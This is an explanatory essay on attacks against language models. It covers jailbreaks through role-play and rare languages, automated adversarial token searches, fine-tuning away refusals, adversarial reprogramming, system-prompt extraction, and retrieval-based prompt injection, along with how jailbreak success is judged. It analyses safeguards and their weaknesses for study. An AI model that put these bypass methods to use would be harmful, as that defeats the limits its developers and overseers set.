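In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the person using the model. NIST calls the attack a jailbreak if it aims to get around limits on the model's output. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but this training usually covers less than the model can do. Some jailbreaks create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example through role-play. Others put the request in a form the model can understand but its safety training probably did not cover, such as an uncommon language.

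Attackers can also search for a jailbreak automatically. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues ran a similar search on GPT-2 and found a short sequence of tokens that made it write racist text, even when the user's sentence was unrelated. No single output would have suited every input, so they searched for a sequence that made the output similar to a set of examples. A sequence computed on one version of GPT-2 also worked on a version about three times as large. The attack was a precursor of jailbreaks rather than a jailbreak itself, because GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

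In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied such methods to models trained to avoid harmful output. They compared two existing attacks that could each add 30 tokens to a conversation, and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen offensive phrase. The better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, and up to 61% of the time against LLaMA, the model Vicuna was based on.

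The attacks' failure against Vicuna could have meant that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the researchers tested the attacks on GPT-2, using problems they had constructed by brute force to have a solution. The better attack solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was poor evidence of safety. The researchers succeeded every time against models that also accept images, where they could use gradients to adjust the pixels. They predicted that better attacks on text would work too. NIST lists several such attacks in its 2025 guide and reports that leading models remained vulnerable to many kinds of jailbreak.

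### When the correct answer is the failure

A jailbreak is a technique, and the attacker's goal is usually misuse. NIST defines misuse enablement as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. A user can get around such restrictions without a jailbreak, for example by fine-tuning a downloaded model until it stops refusing.

When someone misuses a model, a correct answer can be the harmful one. Carlini and colleagues used an altered image to make a model give advice on getting away with murder. The advice was poor, which they attributed to the model's lack of ability, and they expected a better model to give more harmful advice. By contrast, a spam filter that passes a disguised advertisement has made a mistake that a more accurate filter would have avoided.

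Misuse also gives people a reason to attack their own copy of a model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an attacker who could retrain an image classifier would have a trivial task, since they could just ruin its accuracy. But someone who retrains a language model to remove its refusals wants it to keep working, at least on the forbidden task. Researchers are therefore trying to build models that resist such retraining, which is much harder than making them resist altered inputs.

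The closest precursor of misuse is adversarial reprogramming. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made image classifiers perform a task chosen by the attacker. They placed a small picture of one to ten squares inside a larger patterned frame and let the classifier's first ten labels stand for numbers, so that "ostrich" meant ten squares. They computed a frame for each of six networks, and each network then counted the squares correctly at least 97% of the time. Other frames made the networks classify handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy.

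This cannot work on a linear classifier, whose score has the form:

score = w·x + v·p

Here x is the picture, p is the frame, and w and v are the classifier's weights. The frame adds the same amount, v·p, whatever the picture shows, so it can push every answer towards one class but cannot change how the classifier processes the picture. For the same reason, an email could not give instructions to a naive Bayes spam filter. Deep networks are nonlinear, so one part of the input can affect how they process another.

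Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers might use adversarial reprogramming to steal computing power or to make a company's model perform tasks that break the company's code of ethics. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to text, including a version in which the attacker can only query the classifier.

### Stealing the system prompt

A system prompt can be commercially valuable if its developer put a lot of work or expertise into it. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, Stanford student Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions with one short request. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts in some collections, for some models.

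Stealing a developer's prompt differs little from older attacks on secrecy. The attacker is a customer and the victim is the developer, as when Tramèr and colleagues copied models by paying for queries. The stolen text is neither training data nor a learned parameter, so it falls just outside the 2011 definition of a privacy attack, but the *SoK* survey's idea of confidentiality could easily include it. The developer can easily measure an attack's success by comparing the model's output with the real prompt. Some defences do this automatically and block any reply that repeats too much of the prompt, but a paraphrase or translation could get past a simple comparison.

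### Is a jailbreak a kind of evasion?

Carlini and colleagues treat a jailbreak as an adversarial example that aims for harmful output instead of a wrong class. There is a good case for this view, since a chatbot that refuses some requests is in effect sorting requests into two classes. Answering a harmful request is a false negative, and refusing a harmless one is a false positive. Adaptive attacks have also defeated defences for image classifiers, in 2017 and 2018, and for language models, in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

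The analogy is weaker for measuring success. Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score without being secure. Carlini and colleagues had avoided judges by searching for particular words, but in a few cases the model produced the offensive word and then took it back. Labelling each request separately doesn't solve the problem, because a user can split a harmful question into several harmless ones.

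Rando and colleagues also note that jailbreaks have no natural limit comparable to the small changes allowed in image research, since a forbidden answer is a failure whatever the user typed. This contrast fits image classifiers better than spam filters, because a spammer could always rewrite the whole message, and the volunteers who labelled Lowd and Meek's mail disagreed about what counted as spam. Jailbreaks have made these old difficulties worse, but that alone does not make them a new kind of attack.

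The opposing view is that mixing instructions with data, and treating the user as an attacker, requires new categories. This view is strongest for agents, where the most useful defence is to restrict permissions, because a scheme that records only wrong outputs gives engineers no reason to consider permissions. It is weaker for prompt injection in general. In 2026, Apurba and colleagues planted instructions in the past cases that a language model looked up to classify network traffic. The planted text changed the model's label in 35% to 55% of attempts when the model looked up one case, but in only 0.6% to 2.4% when it looked up several. The attacker was an outsider, the victim was the network's owner, and every label was either right or wrong, so this was evasion by a new method. NIST lists direct prompt injection under all four of its attacker goals, which suggests that the term describes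 a technique rather than a goal.

Treating the user as an attacker also has precedents. Tramèr and colleagues' attacker was a paying customer, and Gilmer and colleagues described people who stream a boxing match past a copyright detector, harming a third party. But that detector only failed to block material its attackers already had, whereas a misused language model provides the harmful help itself, which no attack category before 2020 covered. NIST calls misuse a new category specific to generative AI, which is slightly too strong given the reprogrammed image classifiers of 2018. But those attackers had to compute a special frame to get a program that could count squares, while a chatbot's users can ask for almost anything in plain language.
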